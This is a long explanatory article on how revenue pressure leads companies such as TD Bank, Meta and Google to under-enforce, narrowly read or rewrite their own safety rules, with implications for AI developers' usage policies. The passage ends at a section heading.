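# How revenue erodes a company's own safety rules, and what would catch it at AI developers

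## What does it mean for revenue to erode a safety policy?

Many companies have written rules to keep their products and customers from harming other people. Revenue erodes such a rule when enforcing it would cost the company money and the company enforces it less or weakens the rule itself. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had written policies against money laundering, a compliance officer with relevant credentials, and software to screen transactions for signs of crime. But between January 2018 and April 2024, the software screened only about 8% of the bank's transactions, and $18.3 trillion moved through the bank without any automated check.

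Those figures come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in a 2024 plea agreement. The $18.3 trillion is the total value of payments the bank did not monitor, both low-risk and high-risk. Investigators traced about $671 million in suspected criminal money through the bank.

Broadly similar cases have occurred in online advertising and car making. The question now arises for AI developers, who earn their income from the customers they write rules for.

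### Stated policy and operating policy

A company's stated policy is the written rule it has published or adopted internally. Its operating policy is the rule an observer could infer from what the company permits, blocks and punishes. If a road sign gives a limit of 50 and the police stop nobody driving under 70, the operating limit is 70.

Drift is the gradual movement of the operating policy away from the stated policy without an announced decision. The idea comes from research on industrial accidents. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as happening within three limits. The firm goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can do beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push work away from the first limit and staff push it away from the second, and both pushes tend to move it towards accidents unless something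 pushes back. Rasmussen's example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of a shipping company had each been trying to save money locally and none of them could easily see the combined effect of their choices.

Drift in this sense can include decisions. One manager may reject a proposal to tighten enforcement, and two years later another may postpone a project, without anyone ever deciding that the rule no longer applies.

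Violating revenue is income from activity that breaks the company's own rules. The phrase comes from an internal Meta document about scam adverts and other banned advertising, which Reuters journalists quoted in 2025 in work collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. It applies to other companies too. A company that enforces its rules loses revenue from the customers it turns away, but it also has to pay for the staff and software that find them. At TD Bank, the pressure that investigators documented was mostly on spending. Executives expected every department, including the one that policed money laundering, to keep its budget flat from year to year while the group's revenue grew.

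### Three routes

Under-enforcement means that a company keeps a written rule but acts on only some of the breaches it knows about or could easily find. For example, a hypothetical marketplace bans counterfeit watches but removes a listing only after the brand's lawyers have complained three times.

A narrow reading interprets the rule so tightly that the harmful conduct falls outside it. Suppose a lender forbids "hidden fees", and its lawyers conclude that no fee is hidden if it appears somewhere in a forty-page contract. The lender can then report perfect compliance. Meta staff said that some harmful adverts "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

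Rewriting means changing the rule itself to fit the business. For example, a drone maker that promised never to sell to police forces might delete the promise after receiving a large police order.

Management scholars call a gap between policy and practice "decoupling". *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the research on decoupling, argues that this usual definition obscures a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Reading a rule narrowly can produce this second gap. An auditor who checks the lender's conduct against the lender's own reading of its rule will find nothing wrong.

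Some routes are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Rewriting a policy leaves an old text and a new one to compare. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a changelog going back to February 2021 and a link to the previous version. The company posted its latest revision on 21 October 2026, a month before it took effect, and published a short summary, the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). ConductAtlas, an outside service that checks companies' terms for changes, daily where it can, also keeps a record of another AI developer's rules, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

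Some of the changes in OpenAI's log loosened control over customers. In October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register the applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations. Anyone can see when the change was made and debate it, but the motive isn't clear from the log. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop approval queues, because they put customers off. It is also plausible that monitoring applications in use catches more abuse than reviewing descriptions of them beforehand.

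Rewriting a safety rule can be the right thing to do. A company drafting rules for a new product has to guess how people will use it, so some of the rules will forbid harmless things or miss harmful ones. And a company that deletes a rule it no longer intends to enforce at least tells its customers and critics that it has dropped the rule.

Written exceptions are harder to classify. OpenAI reserves the right to exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that tailor the restrictions for certain government customers. Readers of either policy can learn that exceptions may exist, but not what a given customer may do, because the policy doesn't include the terms agreed with that customer.

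Under-enforcement and narrow reading leave almost nothing on the public record. The evidence is inside the company, in things like the number of breaches staff found, the share they acted on, the level of suspicion at which the software intervenes and the guidance that tells reviewers what counts. The public could know that TD Bank had an anti-money-laundering programme (the customer checks, transaction monitoring and reporting that the law requires of a bank), but the detailed account of how little the bank screened came out of a criminal investigation. Outsiders do see individual failures, but every large enforcement system has those. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who discussed the Meta documents in March 2026, thinks the problem is worse for AI, because a model's outputs often have to stay private for good reasons and the gap between what a company knows and what others can verify is wider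 than in social media. His point about privacy seems right, since strangers see a scam advert, while an abusive exchange with a chatbot may be seen only by the abuser and, through its monitoring, the company.

### Telling erosion from error, open revision and fraud

A gap between rule and practice proves little by itself. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly. Even operators of nuclear plants modify their instructions, often sensibly given their workload. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a course page on industrial safety, reports similar criticisms from two safety researchers. Sidney Dekker holds that departures from procedure come before safe outcomes as often as before accidents. Erik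 Hollnagel holds that the variation normally comes from people learning to cope, a "drift to success".

Three other things can look like erosion. The first is honest enforcement error, where the company tries to apply its rule but fails, as when a filter misses a new kind of scam and the staff fix the filter when they find out. The second is open revision, where the company announces that the rule has changed. A rewrite under commercial pressure can be both erosion and open revision, because disclosing the change removes the deception but doesn't settle whether the new rule is worse. The third is planned fraud, where the people responsible never intended to follow the rule and keep it as cover. The same course page distinguishes drift from a deliberate strategy in which people choose an end state and approach it in steps too small for their opponents to notice.

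Three pieces of evidence do most of the work in telling these apart.

**Knowledge of the breach.** According to the Department of Justice's 2011 press release, *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google knew as early as 2003 that it was generally illegal for pharmacies to ship prescription drugs from Canada into the United States. The department says Google was also on notice from that year that Canadian online pharmacies were advertising to Americans through its service, and that it helped some of them improve their adverts until 2009. Google told a reporter, in *Google to settle drug probe for $500 million* (2011), that it had banned the adverts "some time ago" and that it was "obvious with hindsight" that it shouldn't have allowed them. If the department's dates are right, Google had good reason to see the problem at the time.

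**Rejecting a cheaper remedy.** A company may know of a breach but be unable to stop it at a tolerable cost, so it matters whether the company rejected cheaper fixes. Google had already blocked pharmacies in countries other than Canada, which suggests that it could have blocked the Canadian ones. At TD Bank, the executive in charge of anti-money-laundering work blamed old technology for the failure to update the monitoring software. That might explain a delay in rebuilding the system, but not the lack of effective manual checks or other stopgaps in the meantime, which the Department of Justice also records. In 2012 the bank's own assessment raised the risk rating of domestic electronic transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed a way to monitor them, and an executive rejected it.

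The best evidence that revenue eroded a policy is a record from the time that gives revenue or cost as the reason. In 2017 the same TD Bank executive put a project to monitor high-risk customers on hold, partly because of "cost". The Google press release quotes an official on companies' "bid for profits", but it describes no message in which Google's staff gave revenue as their reason for letting the adverts run. Google's motive is therefore an inference, although the evidence is strong that it knew of the breach and fairly strong that it had a workable fix. People don't always write their motives down, so a missing record shouldn't count for much in a company's favour. A mention of money doesn't prove wrongdoing either, because strict enforcement also blocks innocent customers, and a responsible manager has to weigh that. The evidence becomes serious when money decides the matter after the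 company knows of the breach and has a workable fix.

The direction of a company's mistakes can also help show whether revenue is eroding its safety policy. Honest errors should go in both directions, letting some harmful customers through and blocking some harmless ones, and corrections should sometimes tighten the system. From at least 2014 to late 2022, TD Bank added no new monitoring scenarios (the rules its software uses to pick out suspicious transactions) and removed at least nine. Almost all of the few changes it made reduced the number of alerts, and with it the cost of reviewing them.

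These tests distinguish erosion from error better than they distinguish it from fraud. To identify fraud, it helps to know what people intended when they adopted the rule or designed the product, and whether they were hiding something from the start. Erosion can also turn into deception. TD Bank's compliance leaders told their regulator in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the monitoring of high-risk customers was in development, but the bank never put it in place. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressures. When the response developed locally, without coordination across the firm, it could be either intentional or unplanned. It therefore seems safer to classify each decision separately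 than to apply one label to a whole company.

### Who wrote the rule

The companies in these cases had different degrees of control over their own rules. Platforms mostly write their own advertising standards. Meta's *Unacceptable Business Practices* forbids adverts that use "identified deceptive or misleading practices". Fraud by advertisers is illegal whatever Meta writes, but Meta chose those words, decides which practices it has identified, and can change the text when it likes.

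A bank has much less freedom to rewrite its rules. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires written policies and controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and checks on customers. A bank's internal policy largely restates that law. TD Bank could not have solved its budget problem by announcing a weaker programme, and its failure to maintain an adequate one was itself a crime. Similarly, a car maker can't raise its own legal emissions limits. Where the law prevents a company from rewriting its rules, commercial pressure would probably lead to under-enforcement, narrow interpretation or concealment, which are also the hardest for outsiders to detect.

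AI developers have two kinds of rules that are easy to confuse. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. A safety framework is a developer's published commitments on how it tests, secures and releases its models.

AI developers mostly write their own usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make these policies legally binding by including them in terms of service or copyright licences. The customer's obligation is to the developer, which can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Someone harmed by that customer generally has no right under the contract to make the developer act, and would have to rely on some other law. Consumer-protection law may apply if a company misdescribes its enforcement, but the claim would be about the description, so the company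 could respond by promising less.

Safety frameworks also began as rules that developers wrote for themselves, and California law now enforces them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. It can still replace the framework with a weaker one if the current one proves expensive.

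The same law requires much less for usage policies. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists usage restrictions among the items a developer must publish before it deploys a new frontier model. The penalty section covers failure to publish the required documents, but it doesn't mention a developer that publishes its usage restrictions and then doesn't enforce them.

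## How did advertising platforms come to profit from adverts their own rules banned?

Facebook, Instagram and Google sell advertising space by automated auction. An advertiser opens an account, uploads an advert, chooses an audience and bids against other advertisers to appear on users' screens. On Meta's platforms, most advertisers need only a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number to start. The platforms earn money from dishonest adverts as well as honest ones.

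Most of what the public knows about how Meta handled banned adverts comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025 (the articles are in the Pulitzer Prizes collection). Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, legal, engineering and safety teams wrote the documents over about four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". That objection is hard to test because outsiders mostly have only the passages Reuters chose to report.

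### What Meta thought it was earning

In late 2024 Meta staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower because the estimate included many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give the later figure. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company would say only that fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue. Stone also said that staff made the estimate to validate planned spending on enforcement. Staff justifying a budget have some reason to overcount, so he may be right that the estimate was too high, but nobody outside Meta can tell by how much.

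A separate estimate covered only "higher risk" scam adverts, the ones with clear signs of fraud. Staff wrote in December 2024 that users saw about 15 billion of these a day, and they put the annual revenue from them at about $7 billion. The 15 billion must count showings rather than distinct adverts, since the two figures imply that Meta earned about an eighth of a cent per showing.

Stone answered that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The fall in reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because users who get no response may stop reporting. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

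Comparing Meta with other companies is also difficult because, as Platformer points out, no platform publishes how common scams are. A company may remove more scam adverts because it enforces better or because it has more of them to remove. Google's removal of 415 million in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that Meta does worse, though Platformer offers it as a sign of that. Meta's own staff provided better evidence in April 2025, when they reviewed forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

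The problem had grown while Meta spent little on it. In 2022 the company classed scam adverts as a "low severity" user experience problem, and staff wrote of a "lack of investment" in automated detection. Managers told them to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset advertisers. Meta then laid off the whole team handling advertisers' brand complaints and restricted safety staff's use of computing power while investing in virtual reality and AI. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam adverts.

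In October 2024 executives presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach, which was to concentrate on countries where the company expected regulators to act soon. Executives then decided to reduce the share of revenue that came from adverts breaking the company's rules from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Staff had warned that suddenly losing this income could upset the company's business projections, and had calculated that any fines would be less than the income from the adverts.

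No filter catches everything, so a target above zero isn't damning in itself, and Stone described the targets as aggressive. Reaching 5.8% would cut the share of revenue from banned adverts by more than two-fifths, but Meta would still earn about $9.5 billion a year from them if its total revenue stayed at the 2024 level of $164.5 billion.

### From suspicion to a ban

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. The company bans an advertiser only if the estimate is 95% or more. It lets suspicious advertisers below that threshold keep advertising but charges them more.

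A simple model shows what a 95% threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud. If the company leaves the advertiser alone, its expected loss is *p* times the cost of a missed fraud. If it blocks the advertiser, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong block. It should therefore block when

*p* × (cost of a missed fraud) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong block).

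At the 95% threshold, the expected cost of blocking an advertiser equals the expected cost of letting it through. The company therefore behaves as if blocking one honest advertiser were as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones through (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). The ratio would be 4 at a threshold of 80% and 1 at a threshold of 50%.

The model assumes that the company wants to minimise its expected losses, that every mistake of a given kind costs the same and that the software's probabilities are accurate. If the probabilities are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% are frauds, and all 1,000 keep their accounts. But such software can be overconfident. If only 70% of advertisers with a score of 95% were frauds, the implied ratio would be about 2.3, and the high threshold would look like a sensible precaution against inaccurate predictions.

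The model also allows only two choices, while Meta has a third, which is to charge the higher price. Suppose the higher price prevents half the harm of leaving a scammer on the platform, and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. The ratio is then 19 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 10.6. These inputs are invented, but they show that a middle option makes the threshold less extreme without making it neutral.

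The model includes only the company's own costs. Meta loses an honest advertiser's business as soon as it blocks them, but when a user loses their savings to a scam, Meta loses money only if a regulator fines it, a court orders it to pay or people stop using its platforms. A threshold of 95% could therefore be right for Meta's profits but much too high for everyone else.

Meta calls the higher prices "penalty bids". Suppose an honest shoe shop bids $10 for an advert slot. A suspected scammer could normally win by bidding slightly more, but with the penalty might have to pay $15. The scammer wins fewer auctions, so fewer people see the scam, but Meta collects more from each auction the scammer wins. The extra money offsets part of the revenue Meta loses from the scam adverts it no longer shows.

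Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta didn't profit from them overall, which counts against the accusation that it introduced them to make money from fraud. A ban would still have cost Meta more. Penalty bids probably work worst against the most lucrative scams, because a fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can afford to pay extra for adverts.

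Meta also used the surcharge on an advertiser it had already found breaking its rules. In 2024 its staff determined that more than half the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta raised the prices it charged the company. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but gave no date. A Reuters journalist who tried to visit the company's headquarters found that the address did not exist.

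Meta also tolerated more offences from advertisers that spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. An account that runs thousands of adverts will attract more false alarms, which is a legitimate reason to give it more room, but a limit on the percentage of bad adverts would allow for that and treat large and small customers alike. Reuters reports no reply from Meta on the strike limits or the 95% threshold.

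Some scams never reached any of these stages, because Meta's staff read the rules as not covering them. In autumn 2024 police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included adverts for fake concert tickets and job offers from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta told the team that vetted questionable advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million of the about $90 billion it took in. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, adding that the figure had to include revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and wasn't a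 hard limit.

If 10% of the $90 billion came from adverts that broke the rules, those adverts brought in about $9 billion. A $135 million allowance would let the team remove 1.5% of that revenue. This assumes that the 2024 projection still held in 2025, that the team made no mistakes and that nobody else bought the advertising space.

The answer changes under different assumptions but stays small. If the violating share had already fallen to 7.3%, the team could have removed about 2.1% of that smaller total. If honest advertisers accounted for a quarter of the lost revenue, it could have removed 1.1% of the original $9 billion. The last assumption, that no other advert replaces the lost revenue, is the weakest, because in an auction the next-highest bidder takes the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. If replacement bids made up half the loss, the team could have removed 3%.

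Meta's own target gives Stone's reply some support. Cutting the violating share from 10.1% to 7.3% within a year meant removing adverts worth 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the half-year allowance. Under a strict cap, Meta couldn't have expected this team alone to hit that target unless other advertisers replaced almost all the lost income. Either Meta expected other teams and tools to make most of the reduction, or the cap was less strict than the manager's message suggests. But even a loose cap can change what staff do, because a manager who writes "Let's be cautious" is telling the team to hesitate before blocking a large customer.

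### The Chinese agencies

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese businesses advertise on them to people abroad. Their adverts brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta staff calculated that about 19% of that revenue, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned adverts.

Eleven large Chinese agencies sell most of the advertising, for a commission of about 10%. They let smaller agencies place adverts through their accounts, so Meta often doesn't know who the final customer is. The large agencies also have a protection that Meta staff called "mistake prevention". Meta's software often takes down an ordinary customer's advert as soon as it flags it, but a flagged advert from one of these agencies keeps running until a person has reviewed it. If the reviewers are busy, the review can take days or never happen.

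The protection has a legitimate purpose, because a faulty filter could halt a large retailer's whole campaign. But a scammer may need only a few days, and staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

Jeff Horwitz, the main reporter on the Reuters stories, tried this route himself in November 2025. He told three agencies that he wanted to run adverts that broke Meta's rules, and all three accepted him for a fee of $30 or less plus commission. His adverts, which asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool suggested improving them with text about "a steady weekly income with our proven system", which he did not use. Reuters then showed Meta that some agencies in its public directory of approved partners were openly offering to break its rules. Meta deleted the directory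 and said it was reviewing the programme.

Meta had shown in 2024 that it could reduce banned advertising from China. It created a team to fight these adverts, and in the second half of that year their share of Meta's revenue from China fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, the team was asked to pause its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. It also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue. Half of the advertising from the newly approved agencies broke the rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze before the end of the year. By mid-2025 banned adverts had risen back to about 16% of revenue from China.

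Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters couldn't establish what Zuckerberg did or what the pivot involved, so it is unclear who closed the team or why. The record does show that Meta knew of a remedy that worked and stopped using it. In February 2025 managers dropped the aim of bringing Chinese adverts up to the standard of other countries and decided to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said they did so to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

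The remedy was expensive. Ten percentage points of Meta's Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, or $920 million in half a year, assuming that legitimate adverts didn't fill the gap. The half-year figure is nearly seven times what the vetting team could later lose under the guardrail.

The clearest written statement of motive comes from May 2025. Staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month, and more than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, after checking that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that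 Meta eventually removed many dozens of accounts. He gave no new figures and didn't dispute the stated reason.

### Cleaning the searches that regulators ran

In 2018, Meta opened its Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms. Japanese regulators were using it in 2024 as a simple test of how well Meta controlled scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, and its staff set out to improve the result.

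They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam adverts. They then ran those searches repeatedly, deleting adverts that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and on the last four days of the exercise they found none. A member of Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the verification rule.

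Stone said that there was nothing misleading about this, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. Each deletion did remove a real scam, but it also made the regulator's searches a worse measure of how many scams remained. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam adverts and a regulator's usual keywords find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the platform has 5% fewer scams, but the regulator's searches no longer find any. Staff intended this effect. They described the goal as making the adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and said they were managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

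Meta then added the technique to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, and staff listed likely search terms country by country. They also changed the library so that every advert appearing in a new search went through the fraud checks again. That change may have caught scams that earlier checks missed, but it concentrated the extra checking on adverts that people outside Meta were looking for.

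The playbook was meant to delay compulsory verification. Staff had written that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective" against scams, and Meta could have introduced them in any country in less than six weeks. Staff put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue if Meta blocked advertisers who stayed unverified. The company chose to accept universal verification only where the law required it, as in Taiwan. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulators and said that verification was "not a silver bullet". He added that 70% of revenue now came from advertisers Meta considered verified. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's, which is a share of revenue.

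### Google and the Canadian pharmacies

Google had faced a criminal investigation of its advertising more than a decade earlier. It began with the arrest of a fugitive wanted for a multimillion-dollar fraud, who had advertised illegal drug sales from Mexico through AdWords, Google's advertising system. He told investigators how he had done it, and they set up undercover websites to advertise drugs the same way.

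According to the Department of Justice, Google knew that the Canadian pharmacies' sales to Americans were generally illegal. The department said Google was also on notice that many of the pharmacies charged extra to supply drugs after an online consultation, without a valid prescription.

Google's written policy allowed some of the pharmacies' adverts. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record* (Schmidt, 2011) that the company relied on outside firms to certify pharmacies. One of them, SquareTrade, checked that a pharmacy had a licence in Canada or an American state, but let the pharmacy vouch for its own compliance with American law. Google later used PharmacyChecker, which refused to certify sellers that shipped controlled drugs but accepted Canadian sellers of other prescription drugs. A certified Canadian pharmacy could therefore follow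 Google's policy while its shipments broke the law.

Other pharmacies got round the policy. Some set up campaigns aimed at people outside the United States, which needed no certificate, and later switched the audience to Americans. Others left drug names out of their adverts so that the system wouldn't send them to a human reviewer. The rule was both too weak and poorly enforced, so the case only partly fits the pattern of a company profiting from what its own policy banned.

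Schmidt recalled hearing around 2004 of possible problems with pharmacy adverts. He attributed the failure to block the certified Canadian pharmacies to "a number of company decisions" and to discussions among many employees over several years. For that reason Google disciplined nobody over the certified pharmacies' adverts, although it did discipline or dismiss several employees who had broken its advertising policies. His description is close to drift, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the failure as collective and was writing under an agreement that barred Google from contradicting the government's facts.

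Google changed its policy quickly once prosecutors were involved. It learned of the investigation at the end of May 2009, and by March 2010 it accepted pharmacy adverts only from pharmacies based in the United States and accredited by the national association of pharmacy regulators. Fewer than 20 online pharmacies in the country qualified. Google also hired an outside company to search for adverts from pharmacies that its checks had missed.

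In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million and accepted responsibility for improperly helping the pharmacies advertise. The sum combined Google's revenue from the adverts with the pharmacies' own revenue from American customers. The lawyers Koustas and Fleder (2011), in *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising*, noted that Google therefore gave up far more than it had earned from the pharmacies, and inferred that it agreed because prosecutors had threatened criminal charges that could have cost it more.

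### The lawsuits against Meta

Peter Neronha, the federal prosecutor in Rhode Island who announced the Google settlement, later became the state's Attorney General. On 22 October 2026 he sued Meta over scam adverts. Two other governments had already done so, and their allegations remain unproved.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. According to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, the territory alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraudulent adverts and charged suspected fraudsters extra instead of removing them. The case also covers harm to children. The territory wants the court to impose civil penalties, order Meta to stop these practices and make it hand over what it gained from them. Stone said that Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations. On 1 September, Simon (2026) reported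 in *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* that Meta had asked the court to dismiss the case, and that the judge was considering whether the two sides should keep exchanging evidence in the meantime.

Santa Clara County in California followed on 11 May 2026, suing Meta on behalf of all Californians under laws against false advertising and unfair business practices. According to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026), the county alleges that Meta used guardrails to block anti-scam work that cost too much, and that it let middlemen sell accounts protected from enforcement. The county also alleges, "on information and belief", that Meta can adjust the volume of scam adverts to smooth its earnings. That legal phrase means the county believes the claim but can't yet prove it. A Meta spokesperson told the Mountain View Voice that the company disputes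 the county's claims and plans to fight the suit.

Rhode Island, the first American state to bring such a case, alleges that Meta broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act by telling users that it worked hard to stop scams while helping advertisers design and target them. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples, including an advert that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, disgorgement and a court-appointed monitor. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Stone, replying for Meta, called the suit "unfounded" and said that Neronha had refused to discuss the company's work against scams. Stone added that Meta had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year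 and expanded advertiser verification.

All three governments draw heavily on the Reuters articles, so their complaints add little independent support for the figures. They sometimes state those figures more loosely than Reuters did. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, presents the projected 10% of revenue as a known share that "comes from" such adverts. Santa Clara's announcement, BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), calls the $7 billion "violating revenue", although Reuters reported that sum for high-risk scams only. If Meta has to hand over documents in these cases, the courts could test the figures and Stone's complaint that Reuters quoted selectively.

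Meta's main legal protection is Section 230, a federal law that broadly protects web companies from lawsuits over what other people post. Two rulings by the same judge on 24 March 2026, both about adverts for fraudulent share schemes, show where that protection may not apply. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) recounts that one group of victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had created some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. The other plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and the judge dismissed their case.

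In June the judge dismissed the first group's case too, despite its earlier success, because a federal law bars certain state-law claims about misleading statements in the sale of securities. Another ruling in July ended two similar cases for the same reason. That law might not block claims about fake medicines or concert tickets, but Section 230 might. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told American Banker that Section 230 could still protect Meta against Santa Clara's suit, though it would not apply to a federal prosecution like the one Google avoided.

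Judges have also disagreed about whether Meta's written rules make promises to its users. In the March case about AI-written adverts, the judge held that the company's terms required users not to post scams but did not bind Meta to stop them. A different judge, in a separate case described in MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*, found "unambiguous and well-defined promises from Meta to users" in the provisions he considered, and let the breach of contract claims proceed.

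## How did banks come to move money their own controls should have stopped?

An anti-money-laundering programme starts when a customer opens an account. The bank checks who the customer is, who owns the business and what activity to expect. Software then produces an alert when payments match a set scenario, such as large cash deposits that leave the account within days. An analyst reviews the alert and dismisses it or passes it on for investigation. An American bank that suspects a crime generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. It must also report every cash transaction above $10,000 and name the person who brought in the cash. If a customer is too risky to keep, the bank closes the account.

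Every alert takes up staff time, so a bank can save money by screening fewer payments, raising the amounts that trigger an alert, hiring fewer analysts or taking longer to close accounts. TD Bank did all of these except raise the trigger amounts across the board, and it didn't check whether its existing amounts were too high.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD had a clear early warning in 2013, when regulators fined it $37.5 million for failing to promptly report roughly $900 million of suspicious activity connected with a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told TD that it needed a procedure for adding scenarios as new risks appeared. In 2020 the bank's internal auditors found that it still had no such procedure.

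TD's executives called their budget rule the "flat cost paradigm". According to the statement of facts that TD agreed with the Department of Justice, the bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the group's head of anti-money-laundering wrote to a more senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed roughly flat. He and the officer responsible for the American programme both listed keeping to the flat budget as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

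FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) states that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers". TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

Work piled up at TD under a flat budget, though a flat budget can be enough if better software makes the work cheaper. FinCEN counted more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and staff were handling fewer than 60% of alerts on time. In 2019 a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", and the anti-money-laundering chief responded in part by looking for "opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank hired more staff and cleared this backlog in 2020. By 2022 it had fewer anti-money-laundering staff than in 2020, though the number of alerts was still rising.

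Executives also cut planned improvements. At an August 2019 meeting on the next year's budget, they listed monitoring projects they could postpone as "opportunities to reduce expenses". They postponed one to develop new scenarios and another to monitor some payments by hand, and the bank never completed either.

### The payments nobody screened

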